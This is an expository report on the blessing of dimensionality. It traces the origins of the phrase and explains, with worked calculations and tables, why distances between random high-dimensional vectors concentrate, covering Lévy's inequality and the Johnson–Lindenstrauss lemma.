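# The blessing of dimensionality: why random high-dimensional vectors lie at nearly equal distances, and where this helps learning systems

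## Vectors, distances and randomness in many dimensions

The blessing of dimensionality is a group of effects that make some problems in statistics and machine learning easier when the data have many dimensions, meaning each data point consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The main idea is that quantities that depend on many independent random numbers, especially the lengths of random vectors and the distances between them, become nearly constant as the number of dimensions grows. A method that relies on this can work better in a thousand dimensions than in three.

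The term "blessing of dimensionality" plays on the older "curse of dimensionality", which refers to the many problems that quickly become much harder to solve as the number of dimensions rises. Both matter to machine learning because learning programs represent pictures, words and sounds as long lists of numbers.

### Vectors, lengths and angles

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension, d, is the length of the list. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra*, give the example (−1.1, 0, 3.6, −7.2), a vector of dimension 4 whose third entry is 3.6. The entries, or coordinates, can stand for anything one can measure. A patient's blood pressure, weight and height form a vector of dimension 3. A black-and-white photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a vector of 1,048,576 brightness values when its rows are written one after another.

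The old way to turn text into a vector is to count its words. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis* (Donoho, 2000) describes web search systems that represent each document by the frequencies of tens of thousands of words. *Linear Algebra II*, Fazel's lecture slides, gives a smaller example in which five Wikipedia articles, including "Veterans Day", "Memorial Day" and "Super Bowl", become vectors of word counts over a dictionary of 4,423 words. The distance between two vectors measures how different the two articles are.

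A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, and each unit outputs a number, its activation, for every input. The activations of one layer, taken in a fixed order, form a vector. In the smaller of the two versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, each word or fragment of a word becomes a vector of 768 activations at every layer, and the average of those vectors can represent a whole sentence. Engineers did not assign meanings to the individual numbers. The vectors are useful because texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together.

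We define how close two vectors are in terms of length. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of a vector x, written |x|, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

|x| = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

The vector (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The Euclidean distance between x and y is |x − y|, the length of the vector obtained by subtracting their coordinates. For example, (3, 4) − (4, 3) = (−1, 1), so the distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is √2, about 1.41. In two or three dimensions, this is the distance a ruler would measure. The calculation is the same in 768 dimensions, with more coordinates, although nobody can picture the straight line between the points.

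We find the angle between two vectors from their dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results: x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle, x·y / (|x||y|), a number between −1 and 1. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), both are 0. The cosine ignores length, which is useful for comparing word counts, because a long article and a short one on the same subject may use words in the same proportions even though their count vectors lie far apart.

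Since the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, one can multiply out |x − y|² just as one multiplies out (a − b)² at school:

|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y

The first pair above gives 25 + 25 − 48 = 2, and the second gives 25 + 25 − 0 = 50. So the distance between two vectors depends on their lengths and their dot product. If every vector in a collection had the same length r and every pair were perpendicular, every dot product would be zero, and any two vectors would lie exactly r√2 apart. A plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions, ordinary space for three, and a space of d dimensions for d. Random vectors in many dimensions come close to this arrangement because of how sums of random numbers behave.

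### Chance and relative spread

A random variable is a number that depends on chance. Its mean is its average value over many repetitions. Its variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical deviation in the variable's own units. If a fair coin toss scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the mean is 1/2. Every toss deviates from the mean by exactly 1/2, so the variance is 1/4 and the standard deviation is 1/2.

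Two random variables are independent if knowing one does not change the odds for the other. The variances of independent variables add up, and much of what follows about high dimensions depends on this rule. For example, the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin has mean 50 and variance 100 × 1/4 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. In 10,000 tosses, the mean is 5,000, the variance is 2,500 and the standard deviation is 50. The standard deviation grows by a factor of ten, but the relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, falls from 10% to 1%.

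| Tosses | Mean number of heads | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.1% |

The mean number of heads grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the standard deviation grows only as the square root of that number, because a surplus of heads in one stretch tends to cancel a surplus of tails in another. The standard deviation as a fraction of the mean therefore falls as one over the square root of the number of tosses. About 95% of the time, 100 tosses will give between 40 and 60 heads, and 10,000 tosses will give between 4,900 and 5,100.

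This is a numerical example of the law of large numbers. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents that law as the best-known form of concentration of measure, the general fact that a smooth function of many weakly dependent random variables is nearly constant. The weak dependence matters. If the 10,000 coins were glued together so that they all landed the same way, the count would be either 0 or 10,000. Its mean would still be 5,000, but its standard deviation would also be 5,000. The relative spread would be 100%, however many coins were glued together.

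A random vector is a vector whose coordinates are determined by chance. The usual model is the Gaussian vector, based on the bell-shaped Gaussian (or normal) distribution, in which about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024) describes a standard Gaussian vector as having d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its probability density at a point x is proportional to e^(−|x|²/2), which depends only on the length of x, so no direction is more likely than any other.

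The density is highest at the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero, but in many dimensions few of the random points lie near it. Ellis finds that the region where the density is at least half its peak value holds about 76% of the points in one dimension, but only 50% in two. Extending the calculation to ten dimensions gives fewer than one point in a thousand. The region near the origin holds so few points because it has very little volume. In ten dimensions, halving a ball's radius reduces its volume to 1/1,024 of the original.

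In d dimensions, with d large, random Gaussian vectors lie in a thin shell around a sphere of radius √d. *High Dimensional Space Oddity* (2024) describes this and warns that intuitions from the plane do not carry over. The squared length of a Gaussian vector is a sum of d independent terms, x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d², just as the number of heads is a sum of independent tosses, and its relative spread shrinks in the same way. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) states that in 768 dimensions, the size of the BERT vectors, virtually every random vector has almost exactly the same length. The same paper wrongly claims that the shell gets thinner relative to its radius "exponentially fast". The relative thickness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is much slower.

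### The curse, and the geometry it shares with the blessing

The term "curse of dimensionality" is older than "blessing of dimensionality" and comes from the American mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. This method finds the best sequence of decisions by tabulating, for every state a system can be in, the value of the best course from there on. Writers often credit the term to his 1957 book on the method, but Ellis finds it already in the preface of a 1956 technical report, where Bellman groups the difficulties of having many variables "under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'".

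The problem is the size of the table, which needs M^d entries if each of d variables can take M values. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, considered three variables with 100 values each, which makes a million entries, and called that "outside of present capabilities". A phone can now easily hold a million numbers, but even with only ten values per variable, a thousandfold increase in memory makes room for just three more variables.

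Donoho retells Bellman's example with the cruder grid of ten points along each axis, which has 10^10 points in 10 dimensions and 10^20 in 20. A computer that checks a billion points a second would take ten seconds for the first grid and more than 3,000 years for the second. Donoho applies the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to searching a high-dimensional space and to approximating or integrating an unknown function over one, because the number of evaluations each needs grows exponentially with the dimension d.

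High dimensions also make learning from examples harder. Suppose someone wants to estimate an unknown function of d variables from n noisy samples, knowing only that its steepness is limited. By a standard result that Donoho cites, no method can guarantee an average squared error that falls faster than n^(−2/(2+d)). At that rate, halving the error takes four times as much data with two variables and about 2,000 times as much with twenty.

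These bounds apply when one knows almost nothing about the function, and extra structure can loosen them considerably. Bellman and Dreyfus proposed storing a polynomial that approximates the function instead of a table of its values. For five variables at a spacing of 0.01, the table needs 10^10 entries, while a polynomial of degree five has 252 coefficients. This saves a great deal of storage if the polynomial fits well, which depends on the function. Their only numerical test had a single variable, and the polynomial values agreed closely with the tabulated ones. Donoho points to a stronger result by the statistician Andrew Barron, who found a class of functions that one can approximate at a rate that does not depend on the dimension.

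The blessing depends on a different kind of structure, in which many coordinates behave alike. Donoho traces it to probability theory, where having many "identical" dimensions makes it possible to average over them. The UC Davis lecture notes *Surprises in high dimensions* compare this with a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single atom, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely because it is an average over millions of atoms. Each added dimension multiplies the space that a search has to cover, but also adds a term to every average over the coordinates.

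Both effects come from the way volume grows. A cube with side s has volume s^d, and the volume of a ball also grows as the d-th power of its radius. This exponent makes Bellman's grid grow exponentially with dimension, and it concentrates the ball's volume near the surface. In 100 dimensions, a ball with 99% of the radius has 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the volume, so the other 63% lies in the outermost hundredth of the radius. In 1,000 dimensions, that layer holds more than 99.99% of the volume. The UC Davis notes compare this to an orange that is almost all peel.

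A random point in such a ball therefore lies almost exactly one radius from the centre. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) describes this as perhaps the simplest case of concentration of measure, and the curse and the blessing as "two sides of the same coin". When a point is nearly the same distance from all the others, the geometry of the data is much simpler to describe, but a program searching a collection for the most similar item has only very small differences in distance to compare.

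## Where the phrase "blessing of dimensionality" came from

The phrase "blessing of dimensionality" appeared about forty years after "curse of dimensionality". Its origin is harder to trace, partly because several people could have made the obvious pun independently. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020), in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, credit it to two works from 1997, a book chapter by the mathematician Paul Kainen on the geometric anomalies of high dimension and a statistics paper by Brown, Hall and Young, *On the Effect of Inliers on the Spatial Median*. An earlier article by Gorban and Tyukin, *Blessing of dimensionality*, mentions only Kainen, and some writers credit Donoho, whose lecture of August 2000 had "Curses and Blessings" in its subtitle. These works describe different effects, so the attribution depends partly on which effect the phrase refers to.

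### Kainen: many parameters, simple methods

Kainen starts from Leonard Kleinrock's finding in the early 1960s that simple approximations are very accurate for heavily used communication networks. He collects other cases in which having many parameters makes a computation easier, and suggests that they are connected to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. He writes that dimensionality "may be a blessing in disguise" for anyone with a suitable way of computing. Gorban and colleagues quote his stronger claim that simple common-sense methods "can yield results which are almost surely optimal".

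His bibliography lists several studies of bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. Finding the best packing can take impractically long, so people use simple rules, such as placing the items from largest to smallest, each in the first bin with room for it. The sizes of n items form a vector of n numbers, so the number of items is the dimension of the problem.

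Suppose each bin has size 1 and the item sizes are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Two items larger than 1/2 can't share a bin, so each needs its own. Each item has an even chance of being larger than 1/2, so 10,000 items will include about 5,000 large ones, give or take 50. Nearly all of these can be paired with a smaller item that almost exactly fills the bin. The rule therefore needs only slightly more than 5,000 bins, and the share of wasted space shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows, whereas with ten items the right partners are often missing.

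*Probabilistic Analysis of Bin Packing Heuristics* has a more general result. For several rules of this kind, under mild conditions on the sizes, the expected number of bins per item approaches a constant as the number of items grows. The chance that the actual number of bins exceeds its expected value by any fixed percentage goes to zero. This is weaker than "almost surely optimal", because a rule can predictably use more bins than necessary.

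Kainen also cites a geometric result that he and Věra Kůrková proved in 1993. The number of directions that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d if every pair only has to be perpendicular to within a fixed tolerance. In *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, Kainen and Kůrková trace the idea to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who introduced such sets of vectors before 1991, and quote an observation about "almost perpendicular lines" by Richard Hamming, a founder of information theory. The 1993 result is the part of Kainen's work closest to what most people now mean by the blessing.

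### Brown, Hall and Young: points too close to the centre

The spatial median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A company solves the same problem when it chooses the best site for a warehouse that sends a separate truck to each shop. Statisticians use the spatial median to measure the centre of a data set because outliers, points far from the rest, have little effect on it.

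One can picture each data point as pulling the candidate centre towards itself. All the pulls have the same strength, however far away the points are, because moving one unit directly towards a point always shortens the distance to it by one unit. The pulls cancel at the median.

Brown and colleagues found that inliers, points very close to the centre, make the spatial median less reliable, and that the effect is strongest in two dimensions. All points pull equally hard on the candidate centre, but the direction of an inlier's pull is unstable. If the candidate centre moves sideways by a small distance s, the pull of a point at distance r turns by an angle of about s/r, which is large when r is tiny. In one dimension a pull can only point left or right, so it cannot turn in this way.

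Brown and colleagues studied the error of the median by writing it as a series of smaller and smaller random terms. In two dimensions, part of the second term approaches a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance. A few inliers largely determine this term. This causes problems for the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by recomputing an estimate on random resamples of the data and handles extreme values poorly. As a remedy, Brown and colleagues suggest a form of Winsorizing, which ordinarily means replacing values beyond some limit with the limit itself.

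The phrase "blessing of dimensionality" does not appear in their abstract, and Gorban and colleagues do not explain why they cite the paper. The most likely reason is that inliers become rare as the number of dimensions, d, grows. If the density of the data is roughly constant near the centre, the chance that a point lands within distance r of the centre grows as r^d, like the volume of a ball. For points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the chance is exactly r^d.

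| Dimension d | Chance of landing within 0.1 of the centre | Expected number among 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000001 |

A rough calculation with the same rule suggests why two dimensions is the bad case. The finer corrections to the median include terms of size 1/r². Such a term exceeds a large number t only if r is less than 1/√t, which has probability proportional to t^(−d/2). In two dimensions this is 1/t, the same rate at which the tails of a Cauchy distribution fall, so the average does not exist. In three dimensions it is t^(−3/2) and in ten it is t^(−5), both of which fall fast enough for the average to exist.

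Extra dimensions help here because the volume near the centre shrinks. This is a separate effect from the averaging over coordinates that makes distances nearly equal. The shrinking volume already makes a difference between two dimensions and three, where averaging reduces the relative spread of the distances between Gaussian points only from 52% to 42%.

One effect can also occur without the other. Suppose half the points are standard Gaussian vectors and the other half are Gaussian vectors typically twice as long. In many dimensions the lengths cluster around √d and 2√d, so their relative spread stays near 33% however large d becomes, but the chance of landing within r of the centre still shrinks as r^d.

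### Donoho's three blessings

In his 2000 lecture, Donoho calls the "blessings" "less widely noted" but gives no source for them, and neither of the 1997 works is among his 68 references. He may well have come up with the phrase independently. Gorban and colleagues credit the lecture with stating the idea clearly. It is also more systematic than either earlier work, since it lists three blessings and gives an example of how to use each.

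Donoho credits the name "concentration of measure" to the mathematician Vitali Milman. The effect is much older than the name. Milman traced it to Paul Lévy, and Kainen and Kůrková write that it stayed obscure for two decades until Milman used it in a proof in 1971. Donoho's example is about choosing variables. Suppose a doctor wants to predict blood pressure from the activity of d genes, only a few of which matter. A standard method scores each possible set of genes by adding the squared prediction errors to a penalty for every gene in the set, then picks the set with the lowest score. Without the penalty, the method would always include useless genes, because each of them matches the noise a little by chance.

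To choose the size of the penalty, let σ² be the variance of the noise and suppose the variables are uncorrelated. A useless variable then reduces the sum of squared errors by σ²z², where z is drawn from a standard Gaussian. Early methods used a penalty of 2σ², which lets in a useless variable whenever z² is greater than 2. This happens about 16% of the time, so on average about 157 of 1,000 useless variables get in. Donoho recommends the later penalty of 2σ² ln d, which lets in an average of about 0.2 useless variables when there are 1,000 of them, and about 0.15 when there are a million.

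The logarithm comes from the tails of the Gaussian distribution. The chance that z is larger than t in either direction falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The largest z among d useless variables is therefore near the t for which d × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t² = 2 ln d. Going from a thousand variables to a million only doubles the penalty, from 13.8σ² to 27.6σ². If the tails fell only as 1/t², the penalty would have to grow in proportion to d, and hardly any real effect would be large enough to exceed it. Concentration of measure guarantees tails that fall as fast as Gaussian tails for a wide class of quantities, and Donoho identifies it as the source of the logarithm.

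**Dimension asymptotics.** Some problems have a simpler answer as d tends to infinity than when d is moderate. Donoho's example is a test for structure in noisy data. The covariance matrix of a data set is a d × d table that records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its top eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the points vary most. If the coordinates are independent and each has variance 1, the true top eigenvalue is 1.

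For noise with variance 1 in every direction, the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1. The estimate from n samples is larger, because it measures variance in the direction where the samples happen to spread the most. When the dimension d and n are both large, the estimate is close to (1 + √(d/n))². For 400 samples in 100 dimensions this is 2.25, which someone expecting 1 could easily mistake for a real pattern.

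A proper test must also account for how much the top eigenvalue varies by chance. Exact formulas going back to Ted Anderson's work in the 1950s assume that d stays fixed while n grows to infinity, and Donoho says that one cannot really use them when n is only proportional to d. Iain Johnstone built on Craig Tracy and Harold Widom's work on very large random matrices and found a relatively easy-to-apply result for d and n growing together. Johnstone derived it for dimensions tending to infinity, but Donoho reports that it is useful for d as small as 5.

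**Approach to a continuum.** Many high-dimensional vectors are samples of a curve, such as a spectrum or a sound recording. Once the samples are close together, adding more changes little, and the vector behaves like the curve itself, which may be easier to analyse. Donoho's example is the Brownian bridge, a random path like that of a diffusing particle, except that it starts and ends at zero. As d grows, the largest of d evenly spaced values approaches the maximum of the whole path. Kolmogorov and Smirnov had already shown that this maximum exceeds x with probability e^(−2x²). The main directions of variation become sampled sine waves, and the first accounts for about 61% of the variance whether d is a hundred or a million.

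Donoho also describes a small experiment with 32 signals of 32 samples each. Every signal rises steadily except for one sudden drop, which comes at a different time in each. He ran JADE, an algorithm for finding the basic patterns that make up a data set, on these signals. The patterns it found closely resemble wavelets, short waves that mathematicians had designed for analysing signals at several scales. There were 16 patterns at the finest scale and 8 at the next. He presumed the resemblance would grow with more samples.

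Concentration of distances needs many coordinates that vary more or less independently. This third blessing relies on almost the opposite condition, that neighbouring samples of a curve are nearly equal. The squared length of a finely sampled Brownian bridge has a relative spread of about 89%, however many samples one takes, compared with 4.5% for 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates.

### The meaning that lasted

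People were still claiming to coin the phrase after Donoho's lecture. A chapter of Princeton lecture notes written at least six years later, *High Dimensional Geometry, Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction*, includes the sentence "I hereby coin a new term: Blessing of dimensionality". The term there refers to simple rules of thumb, such as concentration of measure, that work in high dimensions and fail in low ones.

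Several people seem to have coined the phrase independently, so it makes little sense to look for a single author. Kainen's "blessing in disguise" is the earliest clear use of the pun, and he already connected it with high-dimensional geometry. The case for crediting Brown and colleagues rests on the citation by Gorban and colleagues. Donoho's first blessing is the meaning that has lasted. *Mathematics of Data Science* attributes the blessings to concentration of measure, and *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) applies the phrase to one of its consequences, that a flat surface can easily separate a random point from a large random set.

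In this report, "blessing of dimensionality" means concentration of measure, especially its effect on the distances and angles between random vectors. The phrase is also used for two separate effects, the rarity of inliers and the smoothness of sampled curves.

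## Why the distances between random vectors become nearly equal

If two points have coordinates that are all independent standard Gaussian numbers, the squared distance between them is a sum of independent terms, one for each coordinate. As the number of coordinates increases, the standard deviation of this sum grows more slowly than its mean, just as it does for the number of heads in a run of coin tosses.

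### One pair of points

Let x and y be the two vectors. In each coordinate the difference x_i − y_i is again Gaussian with mean 0, and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent variables add up. The squared difference therefore has mean 2. Its variance depends on the average fourth power of the difference, which for a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance v is 3v². With v = 2 this is 12, and subtracting the square of the mean, 4, leaves a variance of 8. Adding up d independent terms of this kind gives

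mean of |x − y|² = 2d

variance of |x − y|² = 8d

The standard deviation is √(8d). Dividing it by the mean gives a relative spread of √(2/d), which is 14% for d = 100 and 1.4% for d = 10,000.

We can write the squared distance as 2d(1 + δ), where δ is the relative deviation from the mean and has a typical size of √(2/d). For small δ, √(1 + δ) is about 1 + δ/2, so taking the square root halves the relative deviation. The distance is therefore about √(2d), with a relative spread of about 1/√(2d). Multiplying the two gives a standard deviation of about 1, whatever the dimension.

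| Dimension d | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Range holding 95% of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.26 | 0.95 | 42% | 0.66 to 4.32 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 7.1% | 12.2 to 16.1 |
| 768 | 39.2 | 1.00 | 2.6% | 37.2 to 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 141.4 | 1.00 | 0.71% | 139.5 to 143.4 |

Distances become nearly equal only relative to their size. As the dimension increases, distances keep growing, but the gap between a short one and a long one stays at a few units. In three dimensions, the top of the range containing 95% of distances is more than six times the bottom, while in 10,000 dimensions it is only 3% higher.

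The length of a single Gaussian vector follows the same pattern. Since (x − y)/√2 is itself a standard Gaussian vector, lengths are distributed like distances divided by √2, so they lie around √d with a standard deviation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. As d grows, the length minus √d approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/2, not 1 as Donoho's lecture states.

*The blessing of dimensionality for the analysis of climate data* (Christiansen, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the length r of a random Gaussian vector in d dimensions. Its density is proportional to r^(d−1) e^(−r²/2). The first factor grows with r because a larger sphere has more surface, and the second shrinks because Gaussian points become rarer away from the origin. The density peaks at r = √(d − 1). Its logarithm, (d − 1) ln r − r²/2, has second derivative −2 at that peak, as does the logarithm of a Gaussian density with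 variance 1/2. In high dimensions, the length therefore has a variance of about 1/2, and about 8% of vectors are longer than √d by more than 1, compared with 16% if the variance were 1.

### Other distributions

The only specifically Gaussian fact in this calculation was the average fourth power. Suppose instead that the coordinates are independent draws from any distribution with variance σ², and that the average fourth power of their deviation from the mean is κσ⁴. The number κ, which statisticians call the kurtosis, is large when extreme values are common. The same steps then give

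relative spread of the squared distance = √((κ + 1)/(2d))

A Gaussian has κ = 3, which gives √(2/d) again. Coordinates distributed uniformly over an interval have κ = 1.8, and fair coin tosses have κ = 1, the smallest possible value. In 10,000 dimensions the relative spread of the squared distance is 1.4% for Gaussian coordinates, 1.2% for uniform ones and 1% for coin tosses. The distribution affects only the constant in front of 1/√d.

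In *Curse of Dimensionality*, Koski works through the case where each vector is a string of d zeros and ones chosen by fair coin tosses. The distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ, which equals the squared Euclidean distance. A random string differs from any given string, even one that is all zeros, in d/2 positions on average, with a standard deviation of √d/2. For strings of 10,000 digits, about 99.9% of all strings differ from the given one in 4,840 to 5,160 positions.

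The formula requires the average fourth power to be finite, which rules out distributions with very frequent extreme values. The coordinates do not need to have the same distribution or be fully independent. Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005), in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, required only that the fourth powers have bounded averages, that the average variance of the coordinates approaches a constant σ², and that coordinates far apart depend on each other only weakly. Under these conditions, the distance divided by √d approaches √(2σ²). Ahn, Marron and colleagues (2007), in *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions*, relaxed the requirement of near-independence.

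### All pairs at once

In a large collection, some distances can be far from the mean even when a typical distance is close to it. A million points form about 500 billion pairs, so a deviation with a one-in-a-billion chance for each pair would occur about 500 times.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a variable lies more than t from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². For the squared distance, this means that the chance of a deviation larger than a fraction ε of the mean is at most 2/(dε²). Koski uses the inequality (with ε misprinted for ε²) to prove that, for a fixed number of random vectors, the ratio of the largest squared length to the smallest tends to 1 as the dimension grows. The bound is too weak to be useful for a million points, since it requires 10^16 dimensions to guarantee with 99% probability that all 500 billion squared distances lie within 10% of the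 mean.

A much better bound uses the independence of the d terms more fully. *Mathematics of Data Science* derives it for the sum of the squares of independent standard Gaussian variables. To apply it to distances, write z_i = (x_i − y_i)/√2. Every z_i is then a standard Gaussian variable, and the squared distance is 2d times the average of the z_i². Let S be the sum of the d terms z_i² − 1. The squared distance exceeds its mean by more than a fraction ε when S is larger than dε. The bound on the chance of this takes three steps:

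1. For any positive λ, S exceeds dε exactly when e^(λS) exceeds e^(λdε). A positive variable exceeds a threshold with a probability of at most its mean divided by the threshold, so the chance is at most the mean of e^(λS) divided by e^(λdε).
2. Because the terms are independent, the mean of e^(λS) is a product of d equal factors. Each factor is at most e^(2λ²) as long as λ is no larger than 1/4.
3. The chance is therefore at most e^(2dλ² − λdε). This is smallest at λ = ε/4, where it equals e^(−dε²/8).

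The same argument covers distances that are too short. For any ε below 1,

P(squared distance is off by more than a fraction ε) ≤ 2e^(−dε²/8)

The chance now falls exponentially with the dimension, and this makes it possible to deal with all the pairs together. The distances are not independent of one another, since each point belongs to many pairs, but the union bound does not need independence. It says that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. With fewer than n²/2 pairs, the chance that any squared distance is off by more than ε is below n²e^(−dε²/8). To keep this below a small probability p, it is enough to have

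d ≥ 8(2 ln n + ln(1/p))/ε²

For a million points, ε = 0.1 and p = 1%, this gives about 26,000 dimensions. With that many, there is a 99% chance that all 500 billion squared distances are within 10% of the mean, so the distances themselves are within about 5% of √(2d).

The required dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, so a billion points need about 37,000 dimensions, 43% more than a million points need. Halving ε has a much larger effect, quadrupling the dimension for a million points to about 103,000. The bound also overestimates the dimension needed. Using the exact distribution of a sum of squared Gaussians reduces the figure for a million points to about 12,000 at the original ε.

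At dimensions used in practice, the guarantee for all pairs is much looser than the typical variation of a single pair. In 768 dimensions, the size of BERT vectors, the squared distance between two Gaussian points has a standard deviation of about 5% of its mean. For all pairs among 1,000 such points, the bound guarantees with 99% confidence only that every squared distance is within 44% of the mean.

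### The shape of the whole set

When the distances among n points are all equal, the points are the corners of a regular simplex. This is an equilateral triangle for three points, a regular tetrahedron for four, and the corresponding figure in n − 1 dimensions for more. Hall and colleagues showed that a fixed number of random vectors approaches this shape as the dimension grows. They had in mind data such as gene-expression measurements, which record thousands of genes per sample but were so expensive that most data sets had only tens of samples, or perhaps one or two hundred.

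They illustrated the result with sets of three standard Gaussian vectors in 2, 20, 200 and 20,000 dimensions, ten sets for each. Any three points lie in a plane, so they rotated each triangle to a standard position in its plane and plotted it over an equilateral triangle with sides of √(2d). In two dimensions the triangles have all sorts of shapes. At 20 dimensions their corners begin to gather near those of the equilateral triangle, and at 200 the match is good. At 20,000 the sides are about 200 long with a typical deviation of 1, and the ten triangles almost coincide.

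Hall and colleagues describe nearly all the randomness in such data as a random rotation of the simplex. Three vectors in 20,000 dimensions contain 60,000 random numbers, but the shape of the triangle they form depends only on its three side lengths, all close to 200. The rest of the randomness determines which way the triangle faces. Samworth (2016), in *Peter Hall's work on high-dimensional data and classification*, credits the 2005 paper with prompting a great deal of research on data with far more dimensions than samples.

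Nearly equal distances don't guarantee that the points lie near the corners of a regular simplex. A regular simplex with a million corners needs 999,999 dimensions, so a million random points in 26,000 dimensions can't lie near the corners of one, even though every distance is within about 5% of the same value. Small errors in 500 billion distances can together produce a quite different overall shape. Hall and colleagues kept the number of points, n, fixed, and write that a similar argument works when n grows, as long as the dimension d grows faster than n².

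### Lévy's inequality

The squared distance is a sum of independent terms, so the coin-toss argument applies to it directly. Many quantities that are not sums, such as the distance from a random point to the nearest member of a large data set, concentrate in the same way. The general reason goes back to Paul Lévy.

A function f of a point has slope at most η if moving the point by any distance s changes f by at most ηs. Mathematicians call such functions Lipschitz. Draw a point at random from the sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and let M be the median of f, the value that f exceeds half the time. *Blessing of dimensionality* gives Lévy's inequality in the form

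P(|f − M| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−dε²/(2η²))

In many dimensions, then, a function with a limited slope has almost the same value over almost the whole sphere.

The argument is geometric. The set of points where f is at most M covers at least half of the sphere. If we widen this set by a small distance s in every direction, f is at most M + ηs throughout the widened set. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when widened, and even a widened hemisphere misses only a fraction of about e^(−ds²/2) of the sphere, because nearly all the area lies close to the equator. So f exceeds M + ηs on at most about that fraction of the sphere. The same reasoning, applied to the set where f is at least M, shows that f is rarely much below M.

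The inequality also holds around the mean of f, but with a constant c multiplying 2η² in the denominator. The paper gives 9π³, or about 279, as an upper limit for c. For a slope of 1 and ε = 0.05, the median version gives a chance of less than one in 100,000 at d = 10,000, while the mean version gives no useful bound until d is above 150,000. The weakness comes from the proof, since the median version implies that the mean and the median differ by at most about 2.5η/√d.

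When x moves by s, its distance to a fixed point p on the sphere changes by at most s, so this distance has a slope of at most 1 and the inequality applies. The median distance is √2, so nearly every point on the sphere is about √2 away from p. The distance from x to the nearest member of a fixed set of points also has a slope of at most 1, so it is nearly constant too, but its typical value is smaller.

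Lévy's inequality also explains why the standard deviation in the table stays near 1. Gaussian vectors lie close to a sphere of radius √d, where the dimension cancels out of the bound, leaving 2e^(−ε²/(2η²)). A quantity with slope 1 therefore varies by only a few units in any number of dimensions.

*High Dimensional Space Oddity* describes a lamp at the centre of a cube whose corners have all coordinates equal to 1 or −1, with a ball of the same size at every corner. Adding up the balls' shadows to find how much light they block is very difficult, because the balls overlap in complicated ways. It is easier to calculate how far a random line through the centre passes from the nearest corner, since the balls block light along that line if their radius exceeds this distance. In d dimensions the distance is about 0.6√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.28 for all large d. In 10,000 dimensions,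 balls with a radius of 60.3 block half the light, while nearly all of it gets out at a radius of 59.3 and almost none at 61.3.

### Shrinking data with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The same tail bound is useful for data that are not random, provided one multiplies them by random numbers. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that any n points, however large their original dimension p, can be mapped into a space whose dimension is proportional to log n / ε² while changing every squared distance by at most a fraction ε.

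A simple way to build such a map is to fill a table of d rows and p columns with independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each new coordinate of a data point is its dot product with one row, divided by √d. Let v be the difference between two data points. Each new coordinate of v is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance |v|²/d. The new squared length of v is |v|² times the average of d squared standard Gaussians, which is the same kind of average as in the squared distance between two random vectors. So the chance that the map changes this squared distance by more than a fraction ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/8), which doesn't depend on p. A union bound over all pairs completes the proof.

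*Mathematics of Data Science* proves a slightly sharper version by projecting the points onto a random d-dimensional subspace and rescaling. It needs

d ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For a million points and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 11,800 dimensions. The proof guarantees only a one-in-a-million chance that a random map of that size works, so one may have to draw many. With about 17,800 dimensions, the chance of failure is at most one in a million. A million photographs of 1,048,576 pixels each would then shrink by a factor of about 59. BERT vectors have only 768 coordinates, so the lemma gives no reduction for them at this accuracy.

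The map approximately preserves whatever distances the data had. For example, the million corners of a regular simplex are all equally far apart and span 999,999 dimensions. The map sends them into 17,800 dimensions while keeping their squared distances within 10% of the original value. Random Gaussian points give a similar arrangement without any map.

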